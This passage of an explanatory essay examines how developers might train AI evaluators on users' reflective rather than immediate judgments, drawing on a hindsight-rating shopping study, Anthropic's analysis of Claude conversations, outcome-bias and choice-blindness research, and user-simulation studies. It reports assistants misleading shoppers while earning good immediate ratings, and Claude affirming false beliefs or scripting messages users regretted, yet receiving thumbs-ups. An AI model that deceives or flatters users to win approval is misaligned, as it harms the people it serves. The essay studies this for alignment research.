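With γ = 0.9 and r between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when the rater sees no later steps, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. With enough hindsight, the ratings therefore come arbitrarily close to those of someone who has seen everything. The proof assumes that the rater judges by results and that their preferences stay the same. A buyer can see a television's resolution on the first evening, but the effects of a quarrel with a sibling can take years to appear, and the quarrel may change what the user wants from that sibling.

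### Two hundred shoppers

To test the assistants on people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and used ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained with hindsight. The researchers told each participant which feature the product had to have. The participant then asked about the feature or the price, received a reply that the assistant had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5.

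Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing learned nothing new. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate is the share of returns. True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the buyer paid.

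| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are practically identical, since individual ratings varied by about a point around each average. An A/B test that relied on immediate ratings, as OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update largely did, would not have shown either assistant to be better. Yet people who used the first assistant had an average utility below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Their ratings fell by more than a point once they knew what they had bought, while ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant hardly changed.

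Immediate ratings also became more informative. Among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, those who were more satisfied immediately had generally made better purchases. In the other group, satisfaction and purchase quality were not significantly related. This makes sense, because satisfaction can track the quality of a purchase only if the assistant describes the products truthfully.

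The honesty seems to carry over somewhat to other tasks. After the Llama-3-8B assistant was trained only on shopping, its average score on a set of tests for made-up facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight ratings and fell to 0.43 with immediate ratings.

### What the shopping study leaves out

These differences are large, but the task suits the method unusually well. The experimenter assigned the requirement, so there was a correct answer and nobody had to work out what they wanted. Participants finished in about five minutes and received no actual product. If someone returned an imaginary television because it lacked a feature they were told to want, that showed the chatbot had misled them. It is much harder to tell whether hindsight would help someone choose between two jobs, and the study provides little evidence about that.

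The training also relied on raters simulated by a language model. To check them, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios and compared the majority's preference with the model's. The two agreed every time, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, though, a true agreement rate of 80% would still produce ten matches about one time in ten. Comparing the model with the majority also hides disagreement among the people, because a vote of 18 to 12 counts the same as 30 to 0.

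The simulated customer's rating instructions also helped, because they listed misleading information as a reason for the lowest score and accurate information as a reason for a high one. A rater with those instructions who learns that a claim was false will naturally give a low score. Many users would not apply that standard if asked only how they feel about a conversation.

In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770. An assistant trained with hindsight said that A was the only suitable model, and the customer bought it. The racks do adjust, so the purchase looks fine in hindsight, although the customer paid $180 more than necessary. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, because the rater learns about the product they bought and not about the others. They also tested oracle hindsight, where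 the rater gets all the relevant information. Outside a simulation, people nearly always have partial hindsight. The user in the sibling case learns how the sibling responded to the message they sent, but not how the sibling would have responded to the cooler draft.

More realistic simulated raters would help. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains a model to play the user while also producing a hidden evaluation of the assistant, such as a rating or a private thought. Training on ratings alone gave the most accurate feedback but the least realistic simulated user. Adding thoughts and other written reactions made the simulated user more realistic but its feedback somewhat less accurate, so a developer can't assume that the most realistic simulated user will also give the most accurate ratings. The simulator was built from ordinary chat logs, so it mainly learns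 how people react during a conversation, before they know how anything turned out.

### How users rated conversations with Claude

Real consequences sometimes appear in chat logs, because people come back to tell the assistant what happened. In January 2026 researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions published a large study that makes use of this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. A language model read the conversations, so that the researchers didn't have to, and graded each one for three kinds of risk:

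- reality distortion potential, where the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that a neighbour is spying on them
- value judgment distortion potential, where the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, or whether someone is a good person
- action distortion potential, where the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner whatever Claude writes

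Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, such as the sibling case, at roughly 8%. Complete scripts for personal messages were the most common form of action distortion potential.

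The researchers then applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

They also looked for "actualised distortion", meaning signs in the conversation that the risk had become real. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then came back upset and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The share of thumbs-ups was well below average where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments. It was above average where users had taken on false beliefs, because most of them still held those beliefs and saw no reason to complain.

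This fits the shopping study's findings, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used expressed regret as one of the signs that an action had gone wrong, and people who write that they regret following advice tend to press thumbs-down. We therefore can't infer from the low ratings how most users feel after acting on Claude's advice, since someone who sent the message and was content would not be in the group.

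The high ratings for risky conversations are also hard to interpret. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask Claude to confirm a suspicion may be easier to please than people who ask it to fix a spreadsheet, though the pattern held within every topic the researchers checked. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked. Only some users rate anything, and they probably do so when a conversation was especially good or bad. The grader is a language model, and although more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, that is a lenient test when there are only four levels.

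### A preference model and 360 difficult prompts

If users like these conversations, a reward model trained on what people prefer might reward them. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a bad reply could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. They kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a model told to be as validating as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model judged which ones supported the distortion.

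The researchers then had the preference model pick the best reply from larger and larger sets of candidates. If the model favored distorting replies, their share among the winners should have risen with the number of candidates, but it changed little. For comparison, the researchers simulated a preference model that always avoided such replies and one that always chose them.

This reward model does not seem to have learned the preference visible in the thumbs data, perhaps because Anthropic trained it for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. It also gave little protection, showing almost no preference between better and worse replies on prompts where a better one was often available. The judge in this experiment was unreliable, though, and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical advice depending on whether the reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". Choosing the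 best of 32 replies also applies less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning, which can amplify a small bias in the scores much more.

### Regret as a label

Expressions of regret are attractive training labels for an evaluator because they come from users who have seen the consequences of real decisions, and the developer doesn't have to pay for them. A system could search old conversations for these expressions and train a model to recognise the advice that preceded them.

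There is very little of it, however. Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted actions in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%). They regard this as a minimum, since people who regret following advice may never mention it, or may mention it in a new conversation that the researchers couldn't connect to the old one.

Unreported regret is a bigger problem than the rarity of regret. Suppose 1,000 people send an angry message that the assistant drafted, 300 later regret it, and 30 of those come back to say so. A model that treats silence as satisfaction will estimate that 3% of such messages end in regret, when the true figure is 30%. It will also learn more from people who confide in the assistant than from people who have stopped using it, perhaps because of what happened. The television study avoided this by asking every buyer whether they wanted to return the product. A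 developer could do something similar by asking a random sample of users about a past conversation, though many wouldn't reply.

A lack of reported regret is most misleading when the assistant has done the most harm to the user's beliefs. If Claude convinces someone that their family is plotting against them, they could stay satisfied for months. They would need to learn something that contradicted the belief before they changed their rating, and they may already have stopped listening to anyone who could tell them. A regret label can't identify these cases, so an evaluator needs another way to check whether what the assistant said was true.

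A user can regret a message without blaming the assistant for writing it, so a developer also has to separate regret about the assistant ("You made me do stupid things") from regret about the message ("it wasn't me").

### Good decisions that turn out badly

A hindsight rating is a judgment made with one more fact, namely what happened. The buyers in the television study gave their second rating moments after the first, and they were not asked to think for longer, calm down or consider what the assistant could have known. Hindsight rating therefore specifies what extra information people get, but leaves unspecified the other conditions a designer needs to set for a reflection procedure.

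Knowing the outcome can also make a judgment worse. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each from −3 to 3. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would end the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when told the operation succeeded and −0.05 when told the man died.

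The students knew the odds in both versions, so they learned nothing new from the death about whether operating was wise. Across all the matched cases, decisions scored 0.70 higher on average when they turned out well. In other experiments in the same paper, people who were asked whether outcomes should affect such ratings said no, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and also found an effect of outcomes (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

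Baron and Hershey think that outcomes are sometimes relevant. If you don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that they knew of a risk and ignored it. This probably explains why hindsight works so well for televisions. The customer can't see the chatbot's table, and finding that the set lacks 8K is strong evidence that the chatbot made a claim it couldn't support.

In the sibling case, by contrast, nearly everything the assistant knew about the quarrel came from the user, so the sibling's furious reply is little evidence of whether the assistant handled the request well. It is some evidence of how people respond to such messages, and an evaluator that learns from thousands of cases should use it. But an individual user will tend to blame or credit the assistant for luck.

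Luck matters less when a developer can simulate many outcomes for the same piece of advice. If raters score how good or bad each outcome is, the average score is roughly the right value for the gamble. Averaging works less well for comparisons, because they record which outcome is better but not by how much. If raters compare simulated patients who had the bypass with those who didn't, and prefer whichever did better, the bypass wins about 92% of the time. The reward model then gives it a lead of ln(0.92/0.08), or about 2.44. A cosmetic operation with the same death rate could also win 92% of the time and get the same lead, though hardly anyone would take an 8% risk of dying for it. The same fault sent Arthur across the bridge. Liang and colleagues also collected comparisons, but this did little harm because the worst result in their shop was buying the wrong television.

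For advice with serious risks, a developer could show the rater a range of possible outcomes instead of one. In the sibling case, the user might see ten replies the sibling could plausibly have sent, six hostile and four friendly, and judge whether sending the message was worth it. This is closer to a reflective judgment, because the user has to weigh what could have happened. The method relies heavily on the proportions of hostile and friendly replies being accurate.

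### Defending a choice nobody made

Developers often ask raters to explain their ratings, but research on choice blindness suggests that a good explanation doesn't prove a hindsight rating was carefully considered. In the original experiment, by the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and that some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

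Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people comparing chatbot answers, as they would to train a reward model. Fifty online participants explained their choices on a separate page, which sometimes showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

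These findings don't show that people have no real preferences. About 40% of Wu's participants showed some awareness that something was wrong, and some who didn't object still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from people's pupils that they can register a swap without mentioning it. People also notice more when the subject matters to them. Wu cites experiments on moral and political attitudes in which participants caught between a third and a half of the changes. A user would presumably notice if an app showed them a message to their sibling that they had never sent.

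Smaller changes are a more realistic worry. Suppose the assistant kept the two sentences about the sibling's marriage without asking. A week later, the app says, "You decided to keep these two sentences. Are you still happy with that?" The user may well sincerely defend a decision they never made, and the developer will record this as a reflective endorsement. The question can also change what the user thinks later. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in choice blindness experiments can come to like the option they originally rejected.

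Bad labels of this kind are hard to spot afterwards. Wu flipped a share of the labels in a standard dataset and trained reward models on the result. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by less than one percentage point. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest answers nearly destroyed the signal, and raters are most likely to accept a swap on those pairs. So a developer asking a user about an old conversation should show the original text, including who suggested what, and should not summarize the user's decision in the question.

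## Inferring reflective preferences from everyday behaviour

Few people report regretting advice they followed, but platforms record nearly everything their users click, watch and skip. Developers train most recommendation systems on these records by assuming that people want whatever holds their attention. The developer of an evaluator that predicts what people would endorse on reflection can't assume this. The evaluator could still learn from the records if its developer had a model of how behaviour departs from preference, and could use it to infer from people's actions what they would endorse.

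### An impulsive and a deliberate system

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping somebody will move it away. The host notices how much the guest has eaten and refills the bowl.

In their model, two systems control one user who is looking through a series of items, such as short videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive system, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the deliberate system decides. The model counts only the deliberate system's values as the user's real preferences. It has four quantities:

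- v is the average value of an item while the user is still interested
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing
- q is the chance, after each item, that the user is still interested in more
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness

From these they derive

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

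In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wants. The second covers the items they keep watching after they have had enough, each of which brings them no benefit and a loss of W. If the expected value is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the platform makes its videos more and more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
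|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

A company that measured only session length would think it was improving its product until the user suddenly quit. By then, the product would have lost nearly all its value to the user.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because tempting videos can also be better ones. If v rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p rises from 0 to 1, the user gets the most value, 24.7, when p is about 0.68. Sessions are longest, at nearly 40 items, when p is about 0.97, but their value to the user has fallen to zero at that point.

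Longer sessions can also give users less value even when no impulse is involved. If p is 0, q is 0.95 and v is 1.5, the user watches 20 items and gets a value of 10, compared with 10 items and a value of 20 in the top row of the table. This happens when a series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads an answer over five replies would have the same effect.

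*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) compares two recommendation policies in another model. When the platform values future visits almost as much as the present one, the policies produce nearly the same engagement in some settings, yet one is much better for users. An engagement test could easily miss that difference.

### Two users with identical sessions

Suppose Ann and Ben both have a v of 3 and a W of 1. Ann has a q of 0.9 and a p of 0.8. Ben has a q of 0.8 and a p of 0.9, so he loses interest sooner but is more easily hooked. Both watch 14 items on average. Ann wants 10 of the items she watches, so her sessions are worth 20 − 4 = 16. Ben wants only 5 of his, so his sessions are worth 10 − 9 = 1.

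Exchanging p and q doesn't change the distribution of session lengths, so a session of any given length is equally likely for Ann and for Ben. Even with the lengths of a million sessions from each of them, a platform couldn't tell which one it was serving badly.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of data that would help. The platform could ask how many items each person had wanted to watch, and Ann would say about 10 and Ben about 5. It could also ask how satisfied they were after each session. In the model, Ann's longer sessions are worth more to her on average, while the value of Ben's sessions peaks at about nine items and then falls. A prompt to take a break would make Ben leave more often than Ann, because he is more likely to have had enough. For a whole population, the platform could check whether a change that lengthens sessions also reduces the number of people who visit.

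A platform can survey users after a small share of sessions to see whether engagement and satisfaction rise together for a given type of content, then decide how far to trust its much larger records of behaviour. If the survey collects immediate reactions, though, it has the same weaknesses as a thumbs-up.

Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their model to real users. The model assumes that people correctly anticipate what a visit is worth, including the time they will waste. But a user may overestimate that value and keep coming back because a chatbot has flattered them into a false belief, so user growth would not show that users were better off. The model also assumes that the deliberate system is right, though it might be wrong for a user who has learned to trust their anger.

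### Value as a hidden variable

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, don't model the user's impulses. They treat value as a hidden variable V, equal to 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not, and estimate

P(V = 1 | everything the user did with the item)

To connect V, whether a user values an item, to behaviour, the method in "From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" needs one signal with an assumed meaning, called an anchor. For Twitter, the paper uses the "See less often" button and assumes that people almost never value a tweet when they press it.

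An example with invented numbers shows how an anchor works. Suppose users press the button on 0.5% of the tweets they see and never on one they value, and the developer assumes that users don't value half of the tweets they see. Users then press the button on 1% of the tweets they don't value. If they press it on 0.6% of the tweets they clicked, they didn't value about 60% of those tweets. If they press it on 0.1% of the tweets they retweeted, they didn't value about 10% of those. A retweet is therefore better evidence of value than a click.

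Milli and colleagues applied their method to data from millions of Twitter users. The model learned that a retweet is stronger evidence that a user values a tweet than a reply is, and that a reply is stronger evidence than a click. It could also take combinations of actions into account, whereas the usual approach gives each action a fixed number of points and adds them up.

The method requires three assumptions about the anchor:

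- Pressing the button has to carry information about value whatever else the user did.
- It must not affect the other recorded behaviour.
- Once someone has pressed it, the actions that made a press more or less likely must not change what it implies about value.

In practice, people may press the button more often on tweets they have opened, which complicates the calculation. Milli and colleagues deal with this by comparing randomly chosen tweets with tweets chosen by an algorithm, and assume that users value more of the algorithm's choices. They warn that this gives only a rough estimate, because an algorithm trained to get clicks will get more clicks for reasons other than how much users value the tweets.

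The share of tweets that people value is also an assumption. The example assumes half, and a different share would change the percentages but not the order of the signals. The percentages are therefore good enough for ranking, but not for an audit of how many answers users would reject.

If developers knew what share of regretful users report their regret, they could use that share as an anchor to estimate the true rate of regret from the reported rate. But this works only if regretful users are equally likely to report their regret in every kind of conversation they compare, and it misses users who still believe something false that an assistant told them.

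The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means. "See less often" is an immediate reaction, so an evaluator built on it would learn to avoid what people dismiss on the spot, but the user in the sibling case would not have dismissed the angry draft. An evaluator meant to predict reflective judgments would need a reflective anchor, such as the user's verdict after a calm week.

### The same clicks from opposite preferences

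Suppose a user who is shown an outraged headline and a calm one clicks the outraged one 73% of the time. They might value the outraged story 1 point more and choose a little randomly, since sigmoid(1) is 0.73. Or they might value the calm story 1 point more but feel a pull worth 2 points toward the outraged headline. Both explanations predict the same clicks, because sigmoid(−1 + 2) is also 0.73.

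The developer could rewrite both headlines in plain words. If the user really prefers the calm story, they should now click the other one only 27% of the time. But clicks could also drop to 27% if the user loves outrage and the plain headline hid how outrageous the story was. The experiment distinguishes these explanations only if the developer assumes that plain wording removes the original headline's pull and still tells the user what the story is like.

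Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A person who eats cake every day might love cake, or might hate it and be very bad at avoiding it. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

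A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever they wanted.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and chooses perfectly.
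- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always makes the worst choice.

Each of these explanations is only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing a sensible explanation also barely changes its length. Someone who wants money and is fairly good at getting it behaves exactly like someone who hates money and is fairly bad at avoiding it.

These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that it has to contain many details about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still can't distinguish a preference from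 its opposite.

Inferring preferences from behaviour requires normative assumptions, which are claims about what people want or what counts as a mistake that can't be derived from behaviour itself. Researchers often assume that people usually choose what is better for them and make random errors. This rules out the interpretation that someone always makes the worst choice, but it misreads errors that people repeat. For example, someone who opens an app every night against their own wishes will seem to love it. Treating impulses as errors is another normative assumption, and so is deciding whether an anchor's effect on a choice reflects a bias or a preference.

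It might also help to look at how a person reaches a decision. In one example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, researchers could read her code to see which calculation she used, provided that a variable labelled as an estimate of the cards really was one. With a human Alice, they would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

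Despite the theorem, a developer can still test an evaluator of reflective judgments. If the target is a user's verdict after a calm week, the developer can collect some of those verdicts and check the predictions against them. But the developer can't learn from behaviour whether the calm verdict deserves more weight than the angry one, and has already taken a position on that by choosing the reflection procedure.

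### MTRec and the reward behind a click

*MTRec* (2025), a paper from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and three universities, tries to infer how satisfied users privately feel after each action, which it calls their "mental reward". It assumes that users act to maximise the total of these rewards over time. If someone clicks on a story, dislikes it and then avoids the topic, the avoidance is evidence that the click disappointed them.

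The method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards that would make the observed behaviour a good strategy. It estimates a range of rewards for each action because the same video can please someone one day and bore them the next. The developer then trains an ordinary recommendation model to predict clicks, with an additional term that favours recommendations with a high mental reward.

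On Amazon shopping data, the addition raised the ranking accuracy of eight recommendation models, but by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains were larger on a measure meant to approximate performance with live users. In a simulated shop, average click rates rose from 0.54 to 0.68 with one training method and from 0.71 to 0.91 with another. The researchers had trained the mental reward model on simulated visits with click rates above 0.5, so the increase in clicks isn't surprising.

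The paper also reports a seven-day test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, in which average viewing time rose by about 7%. The paper interprets this as a sign of better recommendations. But in the two-system model, viewing time rises both when videos get better and when they get harder to stop watching, so the result doesn't show that anyone was more satisfied.

*MTRec* acknowledges that it is "almost impossible to evaluate the learned mental reward model directly", because nobody has true mental rewards to compare it with. The researchers therefore made two indirect checks. The estimated rewards fell over the first ten steps, as one might expect if users were getting tired. Many actions that people had taken also received low rewards. The researchers interpret this as a gap between what people do and what they prefer, but a model that was wrong about people would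 also produce such a gap.

### Showing people what a model has inferred

The developer can also ask users whether the inference is right. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) translates a model's guesses about someone's preferences into sentences that the person can correct.

A typical preference model represents each option with thousands of numbers, so a single choice could have thousands of explanations. To narrow these down, a language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into a short list of named dimensions. The ten for films include emotional depth and humour. The system links each dimension to a direction in the larger set of numbers and describes a person's preferences using only these dimensions.

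Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, with 20 choices per person. The named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Ten unnamed directions found by a standard statistical method did about as well as the named dimensions for films and slightly worse for dilemmas. Naming the dimensions therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

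Some participants also saw three inferences after each choice. One group could accept or remove each inference, and another could adjust the strength of each one on a five-level scale, for example from "like" to "indifferent". The table compares models that used these corrections with models that used the same ten dimensions without them. A positive preference score means people preferred the corrected profile.

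| Type of correction | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Preference for profile, dilemmas | Preference for profile, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and helped less as it saw more. That result is encouraging for a developer who knows little about each user. In the sibling case, an assistant could tell the user that they seem to care more about being heard than about keeping the peace, and the user could correct that guess before the assistant drafts anything.

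Corrections add information about what people want beyond what their choices show, but a developer still has to assume that people know why they made those choices. The five-level version preselected an answer, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that some people will accept a plausible but wrong explanation of their own choice.

In a study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people who could only accept or remove inferences about films clearly preferred the corrected profiles, although these profiles did not predict their choices any better. They may just have liked the description. But the accuracy test used further quick choices, and someone who watches action films every night while wishing they watched documentaries could be right to endorse a profile that predicts those choices badly. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have had to let people watch the films and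 later ask which ones they were glad to have seen.

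## Asking a language model to simulate the reflective user

A developer can also build an evaluator without asking the user anything. The developer gives a language model a description of the user or a record of past conversations, specifies a reflection procedure, and asks what the user would conclude after following it. For the sibling case, the developer might provide three months of the user's chats and ask whether this person would still want to have sent the message after a week of normal sleep, a look at the care-home contract and a phone call with the sibling. The model outputs a probability, which becomes the score. This method takes the least time and effort, since nobody has to wait a week or collect a label.

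The prompt requires the model to represent the person, supply the information they would gain during the week, and simulate how that information would change their mind. It can fail at each step separately. It may recognise only a type of person, such as a tired carer, and answer for a typical tired carer instead of this user. It has to invent a phone call that never took place, and its verdict depends on whether it imagines the sibling as apologetic or defensive. Even if it gets the person and the facts right, it may overestimate how much a phone call changes people's minds. A reader can't tell from the final probability which of these errors it contains.

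### How well models imitate particular people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a language model can imitate a person when given a lot of information about them. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers gave a model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the paper) information about each person and had it predict survey answers it had not been given.

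| Source of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

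Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by people's consistency with themselves. On that measure, the model with interviews and surveys scores 92%, while giving everybody the most common answer scores 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency the model closes. With interviews and surveys, it closes about two-thirds of the gap, which is still a good result. With demographic facts alone, it closes about 5%.

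A developer may not need a full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But the interviews covered many of the same subjects as the survey. Participants directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. By contrast, three months of a user's requests for recipes and spreadsheet help may contain nothing about how they look back on a family quarrel.

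The interviews also failed to improve predictions of what people did in five economic games played for real money. None of the simulations predicted those choices better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. The simulated players were too rational, staying closer than real people to the choices that earned the most. This bias is a problem for simulating reflection, because a simulated user may seem thoughtful only because the model makes everyone more sensible than they are, while the real user might still be unreasonable about the sibling after a calm week.

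A larger test of digital twins, which are simulations of specific people, gave much worse results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article. Accuracy was 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. Twins scored 0.748, while the same model scored 0.746 with only demographic facts and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20, though this was better than the 0.145 with only demographic facts.

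An earlier test of the same kind of twin had looked more promising. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that those twins reached 71.7% accuracy, which is 87.7% of people's consistency with themselves, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

Park and colleagues' better results may come partly from a stronger model and partly from easier questions, since they predicted attitudes from other attitudes while Peng and colleagues tested their twins on unfamiliar topics. Park and colleagues also checked whether their simulations were just generic. When the model had interviews and surveys, its answers matched the actual person's 73% of the time and those of a model with no personal information 64% of the time. When it had only demographic facts, its answers matched the generic model's more often than the person's. So a model can learn something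 about an individual. But a question about one draft, one sibling and one care home is closer to Peng and colleagues' unfamiliar topics, so the weak correlations they found seem the safer guide to what a developer should expect.

### Right on average and wrong about individuals

Suppose 70 of 100 users would endorse a certain kind of message after a calm week. A model given only this rate, with no information about the individuals, could predict endorsement for 70 users chosen at random. Its total would be exactly right because its mistakes in each direction cancel out, but it would be right about only 58 users on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A model that predicted endorsement for everybody would be right about 70 users, but it would predict that nobody had any regrets.

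*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that reproduces public opinion without interviews or individual records. Its predicted distributions of survey answers differed from the real ones by about 0.06, meaning that roughly 6 in 100 respondents would have to switch answers to make them match. On questions it had not seen, its error was 0.045, but using the national figure gave an error of only 0.056.

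A model's simulated answers may not match those of real groups even on average. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave a recent OpenAI model 640 invented Korean personas and found that its answers differed from those of real demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points. The answers also varied too little. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people who shared those features.

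Predictions that are accurate on average may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether a new version of an assistant will cause more regret overall. An evaluator that decides how to answer one user needs to be right about that user, because errors about other people won't cancel out an error about this one. If 30% of people in this position would regret the message, the evaluator needs to predict whether this user is one of them.

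### Supplying the missing information

The developer can put some of the facts in the prompt, such as the care-home contract, which the assistant may be able to read. The sibling's side of the story is harder to supply, as it was for hindsight simulation, because the model has only the user's account. If the model writes a hurtful reply from the sibling and then predicts that the user will feel hurt, that prediction rests only on its own assumption about the sibling.

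Choosing and wording the real facts is also risky. Jang and colleagues tested this with a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each model, they built 498 simulated participants from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real survey respondents. Among real panel members who took a side, support for resuming rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after presentations and study materials. When the simulated participants read short summaries of both sides' arguments, support fell in five of six models, by as much as 28 points. The summaries may have left out what persuaded people, or the models may have weighed the arguments differently, and a developer who sees only the simulated verdicts can't tell which.

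### Simulating a change of mind

Few studies compare how a model predicts a person will change their mind with how that person's mind actually changes. Those that do cover opinions people gave shortly after reading something, not private decisions a week later.

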